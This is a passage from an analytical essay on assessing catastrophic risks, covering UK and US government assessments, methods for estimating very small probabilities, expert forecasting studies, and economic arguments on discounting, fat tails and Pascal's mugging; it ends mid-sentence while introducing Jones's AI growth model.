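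Much of the argument was about how far ahead the classified assessment should look. At the time it looked two years ahead, and Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended this because longer forecasts are more uncertain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee wanted a five-year period, with an additional 15-year assessment for some risks, including chronic, very unlikely and especially significant ones.

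In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK government agreed to assess risks up to five years ahead where appropriate. It kept a two-year limit for malicious risks, saying that uncertainty became unacceptable beyond that. It also promised a separate method for chronic risks and more than one scenario where different versions of an event would need different responses. It did not commit to a 15-year assessment.

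A 15-year period would have helped with some risks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century becomes 2.7 per cent over 15 years, enough to reach the middle band. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would be 0.015 per cent, and planners would have to look about 200 years ahead to lift it out of the lowest band. A longer horizon therefore cannot by itself make this kind of chart suitable for very rare disasters.

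The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government, offered a more promising approach: focusing more on vulnerability, meaning how badly an event would hurt the country if it happened. Engineers can check whether a hospital would have water during a national blackout even if nobody knows how likely the blackout is. In response to the Academy and the Lords committee, the government promised to consider the idea and, in the meantime, to show more clearly how existing scores took vulnerability into account.

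The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, made several of the same criticisms. It called for an end to reliance on single worst-case scenarios and for more work on prevention, long-term risks and combinations of risks. In its 2025 register, the UK government said it was reshaping its scenarios to include "multiple and varied" ones. In 2023, it had stopped basing the pandemic scenario on influenza. Officials now update the assessment as evidence arrives. In another written answer, *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) said that each update encourages policymakers to look for linked risks.

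These changes deal with much of what went wrong before Covid-19. But the pandemic entry still has a single position on the 2026 chart, for a disease that causes illness in up to half the population. A pathogen that infected a tenth of the population and killed most of those infected would need very different plans. Care workers might refuse to go to work, for example, and families might hide the sick.

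### The American assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defined existential and global catastrophic risk in the United States. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment every ten years and report to Congress. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also asked for estimates for particular threats, where experts could credibly make them, and a forecast of whether the risk would rise or fall over the next decade.

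The chance of some rare disasters becomes noticeable over thirty years. Ord's estimate comes to 5.3 per cent over that period, compared with 0.9 per cent over five years. The Act also addresses harm to civilisation worldwide, whereas British officials mainly score effects inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

RAND carried out the assessment for the department. Its 2024 report covers six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, and AI. For each, RAND looked at deaths, instability in ecosystems and societies, and lost human capability.

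RAND plotted the quality of the evidence against the geographic extent of the harm, whereas the British organise their results around likelihood. A well-documented danger to one continent and a poorly understood danger to the whole world would appear far apart on RAND's chart, but their positions would not show how probable either event is. The chart is most useful for deciding where more research is needed.

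The Act asks for likelihoods, but RAND did not use probabilities as the main basis for comparing hazards because it judged the evidence too uneven and the uncertainty too deep. Craters and layers of ash give scientists a rough idea of how often large asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt. There is no similar record for global nuclear wars or for AI systems that escape human control. If analysts added together estimates for all six hazards, the total could depend mostly on the figures with the least support.

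RAND was right not to present such a total as a measurement, but giving likelihood little prominence also has a drawback. An official with a fixed budget still has to choose between tracking asteroids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. That choice involves a judgment about how likely each disaster is, which others can't challenge unless it is written down.

RAND judged that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade. It attributed this partly to the pace of technological change and weak international coordination.

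RAND's idea of net risk is particularly useful for geoengineering. Suppose warming has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Injecting particles into the stratosphere reduces this to 0.5 per cent, but adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from their sudden interruption. If we ignore the small chance of both happening, the net risk falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent. An official who assessed only the interruption might oppose the project, while one who assessed only warming might support it too readily.

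The calculation is harder when the benefits do not reduce the same risk. An AI system might raise incomes, help researchers develop vaccines and make it easier to design a pathogen. The vaccines can offset some of the danger from the pathogen, but higher incomes do not directly make a pandemic less likely. A single net figure could hide a serious tail risk behind a large ordinary benefit, so analysts also need to show the harms and benefits separately.

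Besides a report, the Act requires the department to add an annex to the federal interagency operational plans, which set out how agencies work together in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and the department must test it in a national exercise within a year of adding it. It is unclear whether the department has finished the annex or held the exercise. The task involves many agencies because, as the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* notes, responsibility for managing risk varies across the federal government.

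In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register, closer to the British model, that would quantify natural and malicious risks to the country's infrastructure and inform federal budgets and private investment. The register could help with risks to power grids and water systems, but its focus on infrastructure makes it much narrower than the assessment Congress ordered in 2022.

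### What each system leaves out

An engineered pathogen could come under several entries in the British register. A deliberate release belongs with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which the UK government groups together for security reasons and plots at their average score. The 2025 edition put an accidental laboratory release in the lowest likelihood band and gave it an impact of 2, a level for which the indicator for deaths is 9 to 40. An escape that started a pandemic would presumably count under the pandemic entry instead.

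Each of these choices is reasonable for an emergency planner, but together they mean that a minister could read the whole chart without learning how bad an unusually lethal engineered virus might be. RAND's assessment directly addresses severe pandemics, natural or engineered, but it does not give the minister a common scale for comparing laboratory inspections with flood defences.

Geoengineering is easier to miss in Britain. It has no entry of its own in the 2025 register or among the 26 chronic risks, so officials would probably notice a sudden interruption of particle injections through work on climate change, if at all. For AI, RAND considers both its effect on other hazards and the possibility that people lose control over their own future. The British government has also considered loss of control, but in a departmental register separate from its main list of emergencies.

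The British process has the advantage of being routine. A department is responsible for each risk, and officials can revise an entry when the evidence changes. Local emergency planners also use the results. The next American assessment is not due until the 2030s, which is far too late for AI or synthetic biology, though it may be soon enough for supervolcanoes.

The House of Lords committee had suggested combining some of these strengths by planning mainly for the common consequences of emergencies, while keeping a short list of risks that have very high consequences or need specialised planning. The UK government replied that it already developed specific capabilities for the most damaging risks. Those capabilities help only with risks that officials have already recognised as the most damaging, and a scale that stops at 1,000 deaths does little to help officials identify them.

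## Whether such risks can be given a probability

If officials extended the scale past 1,000 deaths, they would still need to estimate how likely each disaster is. The British government scores the likelihood of every acute risk on its register, while RAND declined to base its comparison on probabilities. How sensible either choice is depends on where the probabilities come from.

An analyst can estimate the probability of a disaster by counting past events, modelling the steps that would lead to it, or asking experts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data or a model.

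### Counting past events and modelling new ones

Asteroid impacts are the easiest catastrophic risk to give a probability. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an asteroid would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system, but they reject most others.

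Researchers have tried to use small biological attacks to estimate the chance of an enormous one. They assume that deaths follow a power law, in which attacks ten times as deadly are rarer by a fixed factor. This works only if enormous attacks follow the same pattern as small ones. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so we can learn little from them about an engineered virus that does.

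Near misses can supplement a sparse record of disasters. If the chance of an asteroid of a certain size hitting the Earth is 0.4 per cent each year, there is a 67 per cent chance that a century of records will contain no strike, which could lead analysts to underestimate the risk. Records of asteroids that passed close by would help correct the estimate. Near misses are harder to use in estimating the risk of nuclear war, because somebody has to judge how close the Cuban missile crisis came to causing a nuclear war.

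The worst catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out. Analysts can instead divide a disaster into steps that have happened before. Suppose a flu laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a worker becoming infected, and one in ten such infections spreads outside. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape each year.

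The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's inputs. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, critics of the experiments on transmissible flu, used this kind of model to estimate the risk of a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the experiments, used the same model. Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. One reason for the disagreement is that old accident records may overstate the danger if laboratories have become safer, as Fouchier argued they had.

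A risk model can still show where to intervene when its final probability estimate is not useful. Engineers draw fault trees, which show the combinations of smaller failures that would cause a large one. If a laboratory escape requires both a torn glove and a broken air filter, better filters help even if nobody knows exactly how often gloves tear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps AI risks this way without probabilities. One path runs from a model with dangerous biological knowledge to the release of a weapon and then to mass deaths, and each step is a place to intervene.

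For AI, even the list of possible disasters is incomplete. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group should keep inventing detailed catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a government exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta, given the street corner and wind speed. The proposed process would lengthen the list of AI disasters, but underwriters would still have to guess at probabilities for events that have never happened.

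### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a team of scientists calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we shouldn't take this as the probability of catastrophe. It is the probability if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound:

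P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion. The second term is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

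Almost all of that total comes from the two guesses about the flaw. If the scientists improved their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change. Checking the argument would do more to reduce the total. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks, since it would hardly change a calculated risk of 10 per cent.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Some errors are mistakes in calculation, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999. Others come from the model. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked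 the contribution of lithium-7. An accepted theory can also be incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.

When the calculated risk is moderate, an unknown flaw in the calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

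They accept that their own argument might be wrong, but even a 10 per cent chance that it is right can raise a risk estimate a great deal. In their example, the corrected risk is one in a million, so someone who gave their method only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. An influential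 analysis used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk being calculated. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case, which relied partly on the Earth's survival even though nobody could have observed any other outcome. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

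This shows that experts can miss an important flaw in a safety report, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, since the corrected estimate was lower than the original. The formula therefore depends on how often flaws hide real danger, which is the number people know least about.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this in 2008, each of which would still help if the previous one failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped ones made by cosmic rays long ago, and it has survived. And if the black holes were stable, uncharged and fast-growing, they would already have destroyed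 dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Layers of argument are the best protection against a hidden flaw, provided they are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. In practice, arguments share authors and background theories, so the true figure is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano once spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is nearly that reliable.

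Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the limit was about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and wanted specialists from outside physics to help assess it. Physicists began colliding particles in 2009 without any such disaster. That is evidence against a large risk, but we cannot use it to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a trillion.

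### Asking the experts

When Beckstead and Ord wrote about AI for the British government in 2014, they had no accident record or detailed safety calculation to consult, so they used a 2012 survey. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had sent it to the 100 most-cited AI researchers and received 29 replies. It asked about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such machines a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and put an 8 per cent probability on their effect being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

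Beckstead and Ord warned against taking these numbers at face value. Expertise in building AI does not make researchers experts in forecasting its effects on society, and predictions about AI had a mixed record. The answers expressed personal confidence rather than an objective chance. The 29 people who replied also might not have been typical of the 100.

A higher response rate would have fixed only the last of these problems. Averaging many opinions cancels out errors when people make them independently, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may all be wrong in the same direction. The survey is still useful evidence of concern within the field.

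### A tournament with no result until 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, tried to improve on surveys by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 people who took part were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months.

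Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the overall medians, and Narayanan and Kapoor give those for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
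|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The discussion barely narrowed this gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully updating on the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

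The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An institute staff member thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

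When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

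Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably. The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risks by 2100, so we can't use the results to decide which group to believe about extinction.

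Asking forecasters more short-range questions may not settle this either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1 per cent and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under a standard scoring rule, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, because the two differ only on events that hardly ever happen. A good record is evidence of judgement about elections or AI test scores, but very weak evidence that someone can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a far smaller one.

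### The 2026 ranking of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

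The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions, both estimates fell to 12 per cent, but all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more.

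These figures are startling partly because the study defines a catastrophe broadly. The definition covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold in 2005. RAND sets even its lower threshold for a global catastrophe far higher, at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. The risks also can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks overlap and many would probably occur together.

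The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members had nominated themselves, and all of them rated only risks in their own areas, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Small changes in scores could also reorder the ranking, since the five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The study is better evidence that experts expect precautions to help than that dangerous capabilities deserve more money than the next risk in the ranking.

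### Choosing without a single number

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems of deep uncertainty. An analyst tests several policies in many possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them. The analyst then searches for conditions in which that policy fails, and tries to improve it.

Suppose a government is worried about an engineered pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. Expert estimates of the chance of one over the next decade range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost $10 billion and remove 80 per cent of the risk. Banning the research would remove 95 per cent, but would cost $150 billion in lost medicines. The table uses these invented figures to show each policy's cost plus the expected damage that remains.

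| Policy | If the chance is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Screening | $10 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion |
| Ban | $150 billion | $155 billion | $200 billion |

Screening is never more than about $10 billion worse than the best choice. Having no rules could be $800 billion worse, and a ban nearly $150 billion worse. The government can therefore choose screening without deciding which expert is right. But if people could easily make DNA on their own machines, screening might remove only 20 per cent of the risk and would do badly in the last column. Officials would therefore know to investigate how easily people could do this.

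Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is stricter than robustness. In the first column, screening costs about $9 billion more than it saves, so it would fail this condition, although many people would consider it cheap insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that this is a confident claim from people who think nobody can estimate the risk, and that policies should also work if the danger turns out to be high.

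Robust decision making still relies partly on probabilities. If the table had a column for a 1 in 2 chance of a pandemic, screening would be more than $600 billion worse than a ban. Leaving that column out implies that such a high risk is too unlikely to consider. Beard and colleagues argue that governments need numbers to set priorities and to trade one risk against another. Without numbers, officials still make these comparisons, but other people cannot see them. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus adds that written probabilities let other people check who turns out to be right.

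Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then reduce to vague fears again. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

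This is a good objection to basing a ban on a survey median, but a weaker one to writing the estimates down. Much of the false precision disappears if forecasters publish the range and explain how they reached it. For example, the tournament's median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, but a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 12 per cent or more.

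## Weighing a small chance of disaster against large benefits

Officials with even a rough estimate of a disaster's probability can compare the expected harm with the cost of preventing it. Governments do this routinely for road safety and air pollution, using a standard value for each life saved. The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies use $10 million or more. The value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

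The same method works for a technology with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, so removing the risk is worth $80 billion. The United States has about 340 million people, so its share is 340 expected deaths, or $3.4 billion. A $20 billion safety programme would therefore be worth it for the world but not for the US government alone, so individual countries underspend on this public good. The $80 billion figure is on the high side, because it values everyone at the American rate and most people could not pay that much for their own safety.

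The case for spending to reduce catastrophic risks does not depend on unusual ethical views. The American judge Richard Posner, in 2004, and the researcher Jason Matheny, in 2007, used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums even if it gives no weight to future generations.

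### Future generations and discounting

Counting people not yet born makes the expected loss far larger. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. On those assumptions, about 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10 billion lives, over a million times the 8,000 deaths in the first calculation. With an expected loss that large, improving safety justifies almost any delay. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

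Economists usually discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. The table shows how discounting affects the $80 billion, assuming a constant population in which everyone alive has 40 years left, with the future measured in years of present welfare.

| Discount rate | Value of the next 40 years | Value of an endless future | Worth of removing a one in a million extinction risk |
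|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 33 years | $115 billion |
| 1% | 33 years | 100 years | $240 billion |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1,000 years | $2,000 billion |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, counting future generations raises the value of preventing extinction by less than half, while at 0.1 per cent it multiplies that value by about 25. With no discounting and a billion years to come, removing the same risk would be worth well over 10,000 times the world's annual output.

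There are two main reasons to discount future benefits. The first is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. That is a good reason to discount money, but it is much less clear that it applies to lives. The second is pure time preference, which means caring less about what happens later just because it is later. The Stern Review set this rate close to zero for climate change because today's emissions do harm for so long. Anyone who does the same for extinction will place an enormous value on preventing it, unless they have moral objections to counting future people at all.

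### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner thought the low and often unknown probability of catastrophes was among the things that "baffle efforts at responding rationally to them". The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman quoted this remark and tried to work out what a rational response would be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) found that uncertainty about the worst outcomes can matter more than the discount rate. His example was climate change, but the argument applies to any danger with little track record and no clear upper limit on the harm.

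How much weight to give a small chance of disaster depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss is half as likely. The expected loss is then $100 billion from a $1 trillion disaster, $500 billion from a $10 trillion one and $2.5 trillion from a $100 trillion one. Each step adds five times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. A distribution whose extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly has a fat tail. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, very large losses are so improbable that leaving them out barely changes the answer.

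Weitzman's theorem says that limited data create a fat tail even when the underlying process has a thin one. The easiest place to see this is the standard formula for the discount rate:

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²s²

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the expected growth of consumption and s is its standard deviation, or how widely growth might vary. The symbol η measures both how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer and how strongly they dislike risk. If ρ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and η is 2, the first two terms give a rate of 5 per cent. When s is 2 per cent, the third term takes off less than a tenth of a percentage point, and economists often ignore it. When s is 20 per cent, it takes off 8 points and the rate becomes −3 per cent. A guaranteed dollar in the future is then worth more than a dollar today, because people might be desperately poor when it arrives.

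For a new danger, analysts have to estimate s, the spread of the bell curve, from a limited number of observations or studies, which always leave some probability that s is very large. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. The probability of a collapse then shrinks only as a power of its depth, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the amount people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. More data thin the tail, but no finite amount of data thins it enough to make that amount finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

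Weitzman avoided concluding that society should spend everything it has on climate policy by limiting how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, a sort of value of statistical life for humanity as a whole. This makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the limit, which is probably very large and which nobody has measured. Two years later, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. The most useful of those ideas is that an analyst who cuts off the tail because its probabilities are speculative may be leaving out most of the expected harm.

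### Replies to the theorem

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, asks how often the dismal theorem would apply in practice. He imagines a planner who bans building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century, and then repeats the analysis for rarer and stronger earthquakes. In most cases the safe distance soon levels off. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, and the theorem applies.

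Nordhaus shows that a fat tail triggers the dismal theorem only if the tail is very fat or people dislike risk very strongly. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the ten-year periods, usually because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. With a tail of that shape, the theorem would apply only if η, which measures risk aversion, were at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is reassuring about national disasters, but each collapse in the sample happened while other countries could still send food, so the data are weak evidence about a collapse everywhere at once.

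Nordhaus also disputes that the harm is unlimited. Weitzman had put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at roughly 5 per cent, and of more than 20°C at 1 per cent, while calling the estimates "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus used Antarctic ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C. An upper limit like this makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman had partly answered this in advance by arguing that the damage is uncertain even if physics limits the temperature. Nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do to civilisation.

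The most convincing reply is that an infinite loss would require society to pay almost anything to remove even a tiny risk. Nordhaus supposes that an asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. In Weitzman's model without a cap, society should pay this even if the probability is 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. Nobody would accept that, so the loss must have some finite value. If extinction would kill 8 billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion, and removing a one in 10 billion chance of it is worth only $8 million. Spending $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 8,000.

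Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, also argued that the value of an extra dollar cannot sensibly be infinite. If that value has a limit, a fat tail alone does not determine how much to spend, and a thin-tailed risk can justify just as much spending. In 2015 Pindyck and Ian Martin added that governments cannot judge catastrophes one at a time. Money spent on preventing asteroid strikes is not available for preventing pandemics, so a government should not necessarily avert every disaster whose prevention would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

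Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their contribution to the expected loss would not affect what anyone should do. An official choosing how much DNA screening to buy needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce risk, and the theorem does not provide that.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

A cap solves the problem only if it is low enough. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a grant that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million expected lives. By that measure it beats a vaccine that is certain to save a million, although nobody could check whether the grant had worked. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to a certain good outcome, no matter how good the outcome or how small the chance.

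The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed and Bostrom developed. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use secret powers to save 10²⁵ lives in return. The man thinks the chance that the stranger will do this is only one in 10²⁰. But the expected benefit is still 100,000 lives, so by expected value he should hand over the wallet. If he lowers his estimate, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

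One answer is to treat very small probabilities as zero. British officials already do something similar, generally leaving a risk out of their assessment if its chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year. But any threshold is arbitrary, and the result depends on how people divide up a risk. If 10,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 100 million chance of starting a pandemic, an official with a threshold of 1 in 10 million would ignore every one of them, even though together they carry a risk of 1 in 10,000.

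Another response is to cap the value of any outcome at a fixed amount. If the cap is the value of 100 billion lives, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The drawback is that differences above the cap stop mattering. A 51 per cent chance of saving 100 billion lives would beat a 50 per cent chance of saving a trillion, which looks wrong to anyone who thinks each life matters equally.

The third answer is to be more sceptical of bigger claims. If a promise to save ten times as many lives is at least ten times less likely to be true, making it bigger no longer helps the mugger. This fits how people treat strangers who claim secret powers, and it resembles Ord and colleagues' point that wild stories about a dropped pencil cancel out. But no one can say exactly how fast the probability should fall, and the rule could lead people to dismiss true warnings. In 1939, the claim that a single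 bomb could destroy a city would have seemed like one to discount. The rule is reasonable only if good evidence can overcome it, as the physics of fission did.

All of these answers have problems, but the fanaticism objection matters less for the main risks in this field than it first appears. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone is 8 million expected deaths among people alive today, and many experts put the danger from AI higher than that. Such a risk is serious even without counting vast future populations. Fanaticism is a bigger problem for claims about extremely unlikely disasters, and for projects that might reduce the risk by a minute, unmeasurable amount.

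If the possible benefits of a technology have no upper limit, a large enough benefit could justify almost any chance of extinction. This is one result of a model that Jones published before his work on spending.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and there is an annual extinction risk d. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Jones assumes that the growth and the risk are realised at once and that survivors then enjoy the same consumption forever. Society should choose T to maximise

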